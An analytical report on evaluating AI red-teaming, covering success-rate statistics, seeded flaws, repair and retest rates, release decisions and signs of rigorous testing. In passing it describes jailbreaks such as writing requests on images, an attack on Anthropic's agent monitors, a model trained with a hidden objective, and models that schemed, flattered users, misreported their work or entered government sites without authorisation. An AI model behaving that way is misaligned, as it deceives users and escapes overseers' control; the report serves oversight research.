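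The team's best examples are technically simple. One model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the team wrote the request on a picture. In a video-processing product, the team found an outdated component that an attacker could have used to reach internal systems. The finding was specific enough to act on directly, and the owners updated the component and isolated it from the network. Typing prompts into the model would not have uncovered this flaw.

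Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of questions. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on known harms, while red teams can look for harms that nobody has listed. The researchers let language models judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but rely on specialists for medicine, hacking and weapons. They are describing their own company's work, and they don't report how many flaws the team missed.

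For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and participants stressed coverage and variety. Some complained that well-known collections repeated the same request many times in slightly different words.

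Several of the 22 participants doubted that every successful jailbreak was dangerous. A model may answer a question about bomb-making with made-up instructions that don't work. One participant said that only a professional could judge a recipe for poison gas. Yet none of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, and only three had studied attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. Fifteen were PhD students, so commercial red teams may work differently.

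### When every attack fails

Suppose testers make *n* attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If all *n* attempts fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1% after 300 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

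Even at a true success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who also tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test is therefore most reassuring when the testers made many more attempts than a real attacker could before the developer noticed.

AI testing breaks the assumptions behind this formula. Attempts are rarely independent. If a team runs ten prompts 100 times each, it has made 1,000 attempts but learned about only ten prompts. Even if none of the ten ever works, up to 26% of similar prompts might. Attackers may also use methods the testers never tried.

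The judge can miss successes too. In the experiment with eight judges, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 replies that the human reader counted as successes. A judge that catches only 27 out of 48 raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. The calculation also applies to only one version of the model, so it is weak evidence about the next one.

### How far a clean report changes the odds

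A clean report should make readers more confident in a system, but how much more depends on the share of serious flaws the test would catch. If 900 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw, a weak test that catches 20% of such flaws will give clean reports to 720 flawed systems, as well as to the 100 systems without one. Of those 820 systems, 88% are flawed, so a clean report lowers the estimated chance of a serious flaw only from 90% to 88%.

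A test that catches 80% misses the flaw in 180 systems. Together with the 100 sound ones, that makes 280 clean reports, of which 64% belong to flawed systems. In general, if the chance of a flaw beforehand is *b* and the test catches a share *c* of such flaws, the chance after a clean report is:

*b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)]

| Share of serious flaws the test catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, if it was 90% before | If it was 50% before |
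|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 44% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

The 90% starting chance is an assumption, but a plausible one for a new chatbot, since all six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared found problems. It would be too high for a system that has been through several rounds of attack and repair. The calculation also assumes that the test never reports a serious flaw that isn't there, but automatic judges sometimes do.

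The share of flaws that the test catches is the hardest number to provide. A team might catch nearly every prompt that produces hate speech and almost none of the ways to misuse an agent with access to email. One overall figure would hide that difference, so readers should ask about the kind of flaw that worries them.

A second test can help a lot. If another team also catches 80% of flaws and its misses are unrelated to the first team's, two clean reports lower the chance of a flaw from 90% to 26%. If the second team repeats the first team's prompts, the chance stays near 64%. Two automated tools that use the same model to write attacks may be closer to the second case.

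Selective publication has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer commissions three separate tests, each of which catches 80% of flaws, and publishes a clean report if it gets at least one. A flawed system would produce at least one clean report 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Anyone who saw only that report should put the chance of a flaw at 81%, rather than the 64% for a single test. Registering each test before it began would remove this uncertainty.

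### Estimating the flaws nobody found

When two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a clue to how much both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula and notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

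Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, its 15 findings imply a total of 60:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

The teams have seen 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain unseen. The simple formula tends to be inaccurate when the counts are small. A corrected version, which appears in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving an estimated total of (21 × 16) / 6 − 1 = 55 flaws.

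Both versions assume that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find and that nobody changes the system between the tests. Some real flaws are much harder to find than others, as the browser data suggest. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 14 flaws and about five are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 38 instead of the true 100.

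Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one team knows biology and the other knows hacking, their lists will hardly overlap even when together they have found nearly everything, so the estimate will be too high. Both errors can occur in the same exercise, and they may not cancel out.

Counting is harder in AI red teaming because it is often unclear whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. If a stricter reviewer accepted only two of the five shared findings as matches, the estimate would rise from 60 to 150. The method is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If two competent teams with similar skills find few of the same flaws, they have probably missed many others. A large overlap is less informative, since both teams may have found only the easy flaws.

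### Planting flaws to test the testers

The share of flaws that a test catches is the key number in judging a clean report. To measure it directly, somebody plants flaws (called seeded flaws) in the system without telling the testers what they are, then counts how many they find. The payment-card experiment, in which researchers ordered scans of a shop with 35 known flaws, worked on the same principle.

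To seed flaws in an AI system, the organiser could switch off a filter for one dangerous topic, train the model to comply when a request contains an unusual phrase, or give an agent a tool with a known weakness. If the testers find six of ten seeded flaws, the best estimate is that they catch 60%. With only ten flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If the chance of a serious flaw was 90% before testing, a clean report from these testers would lower it to between 52% and 87%. Even a rough measurement is better than a guess, and seeding more flaws would narrow the range.

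The number of seeded flaws in a system can affect the share that testers find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on computer code with a known number of flaws per file. Llama 3.3 found 94% of the flaws in files with one flaw and 62% in files with three. Qwen 2.5 fell from 91% with one flaw to 39% with nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. These were older models reading code, not red teams attacking a chatbot, but people may also search less after a few good findings. An organiser could check for this by giving some testers a system with one seeded flaw and others a system with several.

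Anthropic researchers tried something close to this in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, while the others could also study its internals and training data. The exercise tested methods for auditing a model's aims, and four teams looking for one flaw cannot give a reliable catch rate. But the same design would work for teams that attack safeguards.

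Seeded flaws are useful only if they resemble the flaws that matter. A developer can easily plant a forbidden phrase that unlocks the model, but imitating a weakness nobody has thought of yet is much harder. A developer could also plant easy-to-find flaws and then advertise a high catch rate. Someone other than the developer or the testers should therefore choose the flaws. The developer must remove all of them before release.

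## What happens after a finding

Even a serious, well-documented finding protects nobody until somebody acts on it. In computer security, the tester's report should lead to triage (deciding which findings are real and which to fix first), repairs and a retest. The developer of a new AI model also has to decide whether to release it.

| Stage | What should happen | How a finding can stop there |
|---|---|---|
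| Report | The testers send evidence and the steps to reproduce the flaw | The report reaches managers or lawyers but not the engineers |
| Triage | Somebody confirms the flaw, rates its severity and gives it to a named person | The owner rejects it, downgrades it or accepts the risk |
| Repair | Engineers remove the cause | They block only the attack in the report, or never get round to it |
| Retest | Testers repeat the attack and try variations | Nobody asks for a retest |
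| Release decision | Managers compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance | There is no clear limit, or the launch date takes priority |

*Remediate Penetration Test Findings*, guidance from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes that more organisations now commission penetration tests through outside lawyers to protect the report from disclosure. This may be prudent, but it could also make the report harder for engineers to get. The guidance also warns against triaging findings by severity score alone, because a moderate flaw in an exposed system that handles election data can matter more than a higher-scoring flaw elsewhere.

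At the last stage, a company needs a limit it can measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged Meta to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

### How many findings get fixed

The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, ran the tests and co-published the report. The typical organisation fixed 86% of its high-risk findings, but all the organisations together fixed only 52%.

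Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* (2026), an article by Cyentia's co-founder Wade Baker, explains that the first figure counts each firm once, while the second counts each finding once. Suppose seven firms each have 10 findings and fix nine, while three firms each have 50 and fix 20. The median firm fixes 90%, but the ten firms together fix 123 of 220 findings, or 56%.

Cyentia's summary applies the overall rate to all findings, but Baker's article applies it to high-risk ones. Help Net Security's *94% of firms say pentesting is essential* reports that organisations fixed 48% of all findings and 69% of serious ones the previous year, which fits Cyentia's version better. Some of the gap between 86% and 52% may therefore exist because organisations fix their worst flaws first.

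Speed varies even more. The fastest organisations fixed half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. In the 2025 data, the median repair took 67 days, although most organisations aimed for two weeks. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* found that serious flaws got fixed much faster than in 2017, but that the share fixed at all had hardly changed for years.

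Managers may not know how slowly their organisation fixes problems. In the 2026 survey of 450 security staff, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed.

The report also found that teams with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times more likely to fix critical findings within three days than teams that tested for compliance or only occasionally. Cobalt benefits if clients test more often, and organisations with continuous programmes may simply be better run.

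Tests of AI applications had the worst repair record of any type. Testers rated 32% of the findings as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests, and organisations fixed only 38% of those high-risk findings, up from 21% a year earlier. Many of these applications are ordinary business software with a language model inside, so the figure is weak evidence of how the largest AI developers handle flaws in the models themselves.

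### Whether the repairs work

An organisation that marks a flaw as fixed may be wrong. AppSec Labs' *We checked 1237 fixes* covers repairs that a testing company checked at its clients' request between October 2021 and August 2026. Of the 1,159 repairs that got a definite verdict, 307 (26.5%) had failed or only partly worked, some after repeated attempts.

On the first check, the company confirmed only 42% of the repairs. That figure is somewhat harsh, because it counts 337 repairs labelled "mitigated but not verified" as not fixed. Excluding those and a few others with no clear first verdict, the success rate was 63%. The company treated the mitigated repairs separately because a client might, for example, add a firewall rule that blocks the testers' exact attack but leaves the underlying flaw open.

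The most common partial repair fixed only the example in the report. If testers showed that they could open one customer's record without permission, developers added a check to that page but left the next one unprotected. The original attack no longer worked, so the developers could reasonably think they had fixed the problem.

Clients sent back only 1,237 of 4,956 findings for a retest, although it cost nothing extra and the result usually came within hours. AppSec Labs thinks the main reason is that many contracts leave the retest to be arranged later, but it gives no figures. It also sells tests with retests included, so this explanation suits its business. Clients who ask for a retest may be more careful than the rest, in which case the true failure rate would be higher.

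There is much less evidence on how often the same flaw returns the next year. CIS suggests a simple way to measure this, which is to count how many flaws from the previous test report are still in the latest one. Published figures are usually cruder. Security Boulevard's *Despite Pen Testing Efforts, Stubborn Vulnerabilities Persist* (2021) reports that in a 2021 Cobalt survey of 601 security professionals, 60% said they had seen flaws come back after fixing them. That figure doesn't measure what share of flaws returned.

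The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the military for Congress, has no commercial interest in its findings. Its 2018 report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, describes a weapon system in which only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been corrected. The next test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

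A follow-up audit by the US Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that military organisations still did not consistently repair the flaws found by red teams, although they had agreed to every recommendation in the previous audit. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the auditors' reasons included failures to assess how the flaws could affect the organisations' missions and to prioritise money and staff for repairs.

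### The Belfer Center's count of AI companies' responses

No comparable repair rate exists for the most advanced AI models, but a recent study counted how often companies publicly responded to outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* at Harvard in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

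| Stage | Rule for inclusion | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | A distinct finding about a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own public safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant risks | An adverse finding that met criteria the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
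| No documented response | A significant risk with no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented | 154 |

Of the 179 findings, 25 received a response and 154 (86.0%) did not. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly "with explicit attribution", so that readers could connect the change to the finding.

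The researchers also found some response from policymakers to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Most of the 1,120 findings were not adverse results of this kind and needed no repair, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI companies ignore 86% of what evaluators tell them. The study also measured visible responses, not repairs. It would count a company that quietly retrained its model after reading a report as not responding, and it could count a company that announced a new filter as responding even if the filter was easy to evade.

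If all 25 documented responses worked and companies secretly fixed half of the other 154 flaws, the true repair rate would be 57%. If they secretly fixed none, it would be 14%, or less if some of the announced repairs failed. The study's data are consistent with either case. The AppSec Labs data have a similar gap. Only 17% of the findings it reported were confirmed as repaired, but clients must have fixed many others without asking for a check.

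Companies can have decent reasons for saying nothing about a finding. Describing a repair may help attackers, and if five groups report the same weakness, the company may not credit any of them. Some companies had little time to respond, because a finding published in August 2026 was about three months old when the study appeared. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies describe their AI risks, acknowledges that it probably underestimated their precautions because it relied on public documents.

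Even so, the Belfer Center study is good evidence that outsiders usually cannot find out what happened to a serious finding. This is a problem even if the company fixed the flaw, because customers don't know whether they are still exposed, other developers can't learn from the repair, and the original testers don't know what to retest. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and verification like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In the UK's threat-led bank tests, for instance, supervisors track the repairs.

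A public register could show most of what happens after a finding. For each serious finding, the developer would state when it received the report, which model versions were affected, whether it accepted the finding, what it changed and when, and whether anyone outside the company had retested it. Developers would also have to give a reason for each flaw they chose not to fix. The register could leave out the attack prompts and describe sensitive repairs only in general terms.

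An auditor could check a random sample of the existing findings against the companies' internal records. If companies had repaired 25 of 50 sampled findings, the repair rate for all 154 would probably lie between 39% and 61%. This check needs the kind of non-public evidence that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends auditors use. Embedded evaluators, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends, would have enough access.

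### When an AI repair moves the flaw

AI developers usually cannot delete a flaw from a model, so they rely mainly on retraining, filters and limits on access. Retraining can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it. A filter may catch the reported prompt but miss the same request when it is written in another language or split into harmless-looking parts. Restricting a model to vetted customers reduces the number of possible attackers but does not make the model itself safer.

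Each of these can greatly reduce the risk, but a retest that only repeats the original prompt will make the repair look better than it is. Suppose testers find a jailbreak, the developer adds a filter, and the testers then run four checks of 50 attempts each (the figures are invented):

| Check | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt succeeds | 40 | 0 |
| New prompts based on the same trick succeed | 35 | 28 |
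| The reported prompt succeeds with the filter switched off | 40 | 40 |
| The product refuses a harmless request | 1 | 6 |

The developer could truthfully say that the reported attack no longer works. But most of the new variations still work, the model is as dangerous as before if someone gets around the filter, and ordinary users get more pointless refusals.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for their models both with and without safeguards. In a small demonstration, the researchers asked four models weapons-related chemistry questions that were mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

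OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have made them look equally dangerous. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, so it would have looked similar to o1 if only refusals had been tested. But Gemini got only 45% of the chemistry questions right, so o1 would be more useful to an attacker who found a way around the refusals.

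These models are now old. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so the mild questions were only a substitute for a true "before" test, and they stressed that their risk thresholds were arbitrary. But the argument for having both results doesn't depend on those thresholds, and developers broadly accept it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, describes the same two steps. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

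Test results from before mitigation also matter for the developer's own staff and computers. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If a company uses a model internally without the safeguards its customers get, the results from after mitigation don't apply to the version its employees use.

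### Findings and release decisions

None of the six early red-team exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared led a developer to withhold a model. Since then, testing has stopped at least one major release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October after its researchers raised concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

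Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said only that the company had chosen not to release the model. By all three accounts, a bad test result changed what the company did, even though the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided.

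OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time, and the same results might not have stopped a release otherwise. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

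An outside finding seems to have changed a model in 2025. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic released a later version that May and said it had dealt with the main problem.

Developers can also restrict who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Anthropic later reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers and released the more heavily filtered Fable 5.1 to the public. The restriction is consistent with what the tests found, but this doesn't prove a particular finding caused it.

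The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 is harder to classify. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK's AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, with what its system card, *GPT-5.5* (2026), called its "strongest set of safeguards to date".

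OpenAI said its own external red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word. OpenAI did respond to the finding, and its testers' confirmation is some evidence, but blocking the known jailbreaks doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find a new one. AISI could have tested this by spending another six hours on the final version, and OpenAI could have postponed the launch until the configuration problem was solved.

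In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its other tests, including trials with users, had looked good. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It later promised to let such warnings from testers block a launch even when other test results were good.

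## Signs that a red-team exercise applied real pressure

OpenAI's promise to let testers' warnings block a launch is useful because outsiders can later compare it with what the company does. For most red-teaming exercises, readers have only a system card or a blog post from which to judge whether the testers could have found serious flaws and whether the developer would have had to respond.

Seven signs can help show whether a red-team exercise applied real pressure. Two are supported by studies that compared tests with the feature to tests without it, though neither study involved AI. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for the other five, which are marked with an asterisk, so they are inferred from related evidence.

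| Sign | What public documents can show | What only an insider or regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lists exclusions from the scope, with reasons, and someone outside the tested team can challenge them* | The list, the reasons and who may object | Whether the list is complete, and which objections the developer overruled |
| The developer reports effort in hours, attempts and money, and the effort resembles a real attacker's* | The figures, and the testers' skills and tools | Logs and invoices, and how much the attempts differed |
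| Pay or standing rises with severity | Bounty rates, contest rules and total payouts | Experts' contracts, and findings the developer downgraded |
| The developer does not alone select, pay and edit the testers | Who did each of these | Contracts, earlier drafts, and evaluators the developer turned down |
| Somebody measures the share of flaws the testers catch* | The number of seeded flaws, who planted them and how many the testers found | Whether the seeded flaws resembled real ones, and whether anyone tipped off the testers |
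| The developer sets the consequences before the test* | A dated threshold, and the action that follows if a result crosses it | Whether managers moved the threshold or made exceptions |
| The developer publishes adverse results and retests* | The findings, repairs and retest results | The findings it left out |

### Scope and effort

Readers can learn more from a list of what the developer excluded from the scope than from a list of targets. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic published the kinds of hacking it expected the safeguards to block, such as breaking into systems with stolen passwords. It acknowledged that security professionals do the same things legitimately, but said it would block these activities until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Outsiders can therefore see what counts as a successful attack and dispute that definition. They would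 need a second list to see which methods or parts of the product a particular test left out.

Outsiders should be able to challenge the scope because they may worry about different harms than the developer does. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public red-teaming events that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. It cites the criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might name. One event, in Singapore, looked for biased replies across nine countries and languages. A developer that tested mainly in English could easily miss these biases.

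A developer can fake this sign by listing trivial exclusions and omitting the important one, by giving "security" as the reason for every exclusion, or by appointing a challenger whose objections it can ignore. The evidence that scope matters comes mostly from observations by Michel and the UK clients who described public bodies narrowing their tests. Feffer's 2026 experiment also showed that the wording of instructions alone can change an automated attacker's success rate. This evidence doesn't show that publishing the exclusions would make developers test more.

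Effort figures need some interpretation. According to SC Media, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 described a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. That is one attempt every 36 seconds, so most were presumably automated or small variations on each other. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrower ones, on simpler tasks. The outside company 10a Labs also spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed, but it was attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind Fable's safeguards. A criminal group that expected to earn millions from ransomware would be unlikely to stop after 20 hours.

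A developer can inflate its effort figures by counting every rewording as a new attempt, or every hour a program ran as an hour of testing. The number of distinct methods is harder to inflate, although somebody has to decide which methods are distinct. The evidence that effort matters is an experiment in which AISI improved models' hacking performance by up to 59% when it gave them ten times the computing budget. A developer willing to report its effort probably made a serious one, but this is only an inference.

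### Pay and independence

The main evidence for rewarding severity comes from Google's bug bounty, where high-merit reports roughly tripled after the company raised its top rewards. This evidence compares one company before and after a change, and it concerns ordinary software, not AI. Reputation may also motivate testers, since some people enter contests for it, but this is an inference.

A developer can fake this sign of real pressure by advertising a top reward that nobody is likely to win. Outsiders can compare that maximum with the total the developer has paid. If it offers up to $100,000 per flaw and has paid $20,000 in two years, either the system is very hard to break or the developer rates severity strictly. Only someone with access to the rejected and downgraded reports could tell which.

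Outsiders also know least about how much the most skilled testers are paid. In the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, developers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers, such as an hourly rate, but not what they paid experts.

Independence is the sign with the strongest evidence, because researchers tested it in a randomised experiment. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were 80% less likely to pass off an illegal reading as legal under a package of changes that stopped the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

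This sign is easy to imitate on paper. A developer can pay through a foundation it controls, or let an outside body choose from a shortlist of friendly firms. It can also promise not to change the testers' conclusions, then remove the evidence for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. The same rules would suit red-teamers, although waiting periods would be a burden in a field with so few experts.

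### Measuring the testers

The strongest evidence for measuring catch rates is the experiment with the payment-card scanners, where researchers could tell the better services from the worse ones only by using their list of known flaws. There is less evidence for AI, and the idea that a published catch rate is a sign of a serious red-team exercise is inferred from other kinds of testing.

A developer that uses language models as attackers can test the models' judgement before relying on it. David Rein of METR did this while attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that he collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting past Anthropic's controls and asked several models to tell them apart. The best model got 59% right, little better than guessing. A human researcher who answered 12 of the questions got about 90% right. In a second test, Claude Opus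 4.6 needed many tries, hints and full details of the monitor's instructions to produce an attack that worked.

The tests were small and used models from early March 2026, and later models may well do better. Still, if a developer had used one of those models as its only attacker against the monitors, a clean report would have meant very little.

An organiser can fake a high catch rate by planting easy flaws or by quietly telling the testers where to look. An outsider can at least ask who planted the flaws and whether experienced attackers considered them realistic.

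### Consequences and publication

A developer's commitment to act on red-team results is easiest to check when it specifies both the result and the action, such as delaying a launch if testers extract a working attack on a hospital network. Many statements are vaguer. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, but "contributes" could mean anything from giving testers a veto to acknowledging their input without acting on it.

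Anyone can check a dated commitment against later events, but a developer can set a threshold that no plausible result will reach. For example, if only a jailbreak that works on every forbidden request can delay the launch, a model that complies with nine out of ten will pass. A regulator could ask for the draft thresholds and check whether managers relaxed them after early results arrived.

A developer's advance commitment to act on bad results is evidence that some result could change what it does, though the case for this sign rests mainly on argument. A developer may still act on bad results without such a commitment, as OpenAI did when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The commitment is most useful when the results are awkward but not alarming and the launch date is close.

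One recent outside test shows what publishing adverse results and retests can look like. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for each step:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
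| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its results |

The most serious finding was that an early version with the biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the same test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably not have been exposed to the flaw. The perfect score doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the general weakness or mainly this kind of request. But an outsider can follow the finding from discovery to retest, which is rare.

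In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it also retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which can catch fixes that stop working after retraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with plainly reporting that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both of its November models, which led it to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests.

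A developer can appear candid by publishing a few minor failures and withholding the worst, and can fake a retest by repeating only the original prompt. The evidence for this sign is observational. AppSec Labs found that 26.5% of the fixes it could judge had failed or only partly worked, and the Belfer Center found no specific public response to 86% of significant findings about AI models. The first figure is a good reason to retest, but the idea that publishing retests leads to better fixes is an inference.

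### Comparison with other tools

The question bank by Feffer and colleagues covers more than the seven signs. It groups its questions into those for before, during and after an exercise. Organisers have to state which version of the model they will test, why they chose one vulnerability over others, and how much risk they would accept. They also describe the team's expertise and likely blind spots, and say whether its resources match those of a real adversary. Afterwards, they explain why they withheld any details, name who is responsible for repairs, and say how they will judge whether the repairs work.

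This makes it a better tool than the seven signs for planning an exercise. It is weaker for judging one, because most of the questions have no wrong answer. A developer could complete the question bank by truthfully stating that two employees tested the model for an afternoon, that nobody set a threshold and that the report went to the marketing department. The signs are narrower, but they specify what a good answer looks like.

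*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a scale for how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, which it recommends as a starting point for advanced AI in general. Level 2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

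The levels grade the audit of a company, while the signs apply to one red-team attack on its systems. A company could pass a fairly deep audit and still run a weak red-team exercise, although a good auditor should notice.

The auditing proposal adds an idea missing from the seven signs, that findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Anthropic's September card reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Ten weeks later the company released an upgraded model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September result still applies to the older model, but it is only background evidence about the new one.

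CSET (2025), which draws on a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry, is the most useful of the three on measurement. It suggests that a test of safeguards could always include a version of the model without them for comparison. It also suggests measuring the edit distance between successful prompts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into another. If last year's jailbreak works on a new model after five changed words, the safeguards have hardly improved. A large distance is harder to interpret, because a language model can rewrite a prompt in seconds.

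CSET recommends testing whole systems, since many harms depend on the software and people around a model. It also proposes listing the few things a model is allowed to do and testing whether it does anything else, which seems practical for a booking assistant but not for a general chatbot. As an incentive, it considers making developers liable for harm, but notes that the harm from an AI's output is hard to quantify and that liability may not make companies more open.

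### The signs applied to three exercises

The first exercise is the red teaming of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The second is Rein's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. The third is a public pilot run with NIST in autumn 2024, open to any adult living in the US. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, produce nonsensical travel plans or reveal film and television spoilers.

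"Not disclosed" in the table means that METR's account of Rein's work, or the short paper by Kennedy and colleagues on the pilot, does not give the information, though another document might.

| Sign | Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | METR inside Anthropic | NIST's public pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions listed and open to challenge | Partly: Anthropic describes what the safeguards should block and allow | Not disclosed: Rein attacked "a subset" of the systems | Partly: NIST's programme defined three scenarios, but the reasons are not disclosed |
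| Effort reported and realistic | Largely: about 74 hours and 6,500 requests by one outside team, and 6,700 prompts by another | Partly: one person for three weeks, with attempts and cost not disclosed | Partly: 457 people over about two months, with hours, attempts and cost not disclosed |
| Pay or standing rises with severity | Unclear: Anthropic promises crowd workers fair pay, without giving rates | Not disclosed, though METR charges developers nothing | Partly: the 30 top scorers could be picked for a later event, but the scoring is not disclosed |
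| Developer does not alone select, pay and edit | Apparently not met: Anthropic engaged the outside testers and published the results in its own card | Largely: Rein worked for METR, but his METR colleagues received at most a redacted report | Largely: enrolment was open, but control over publication is not disclosed |
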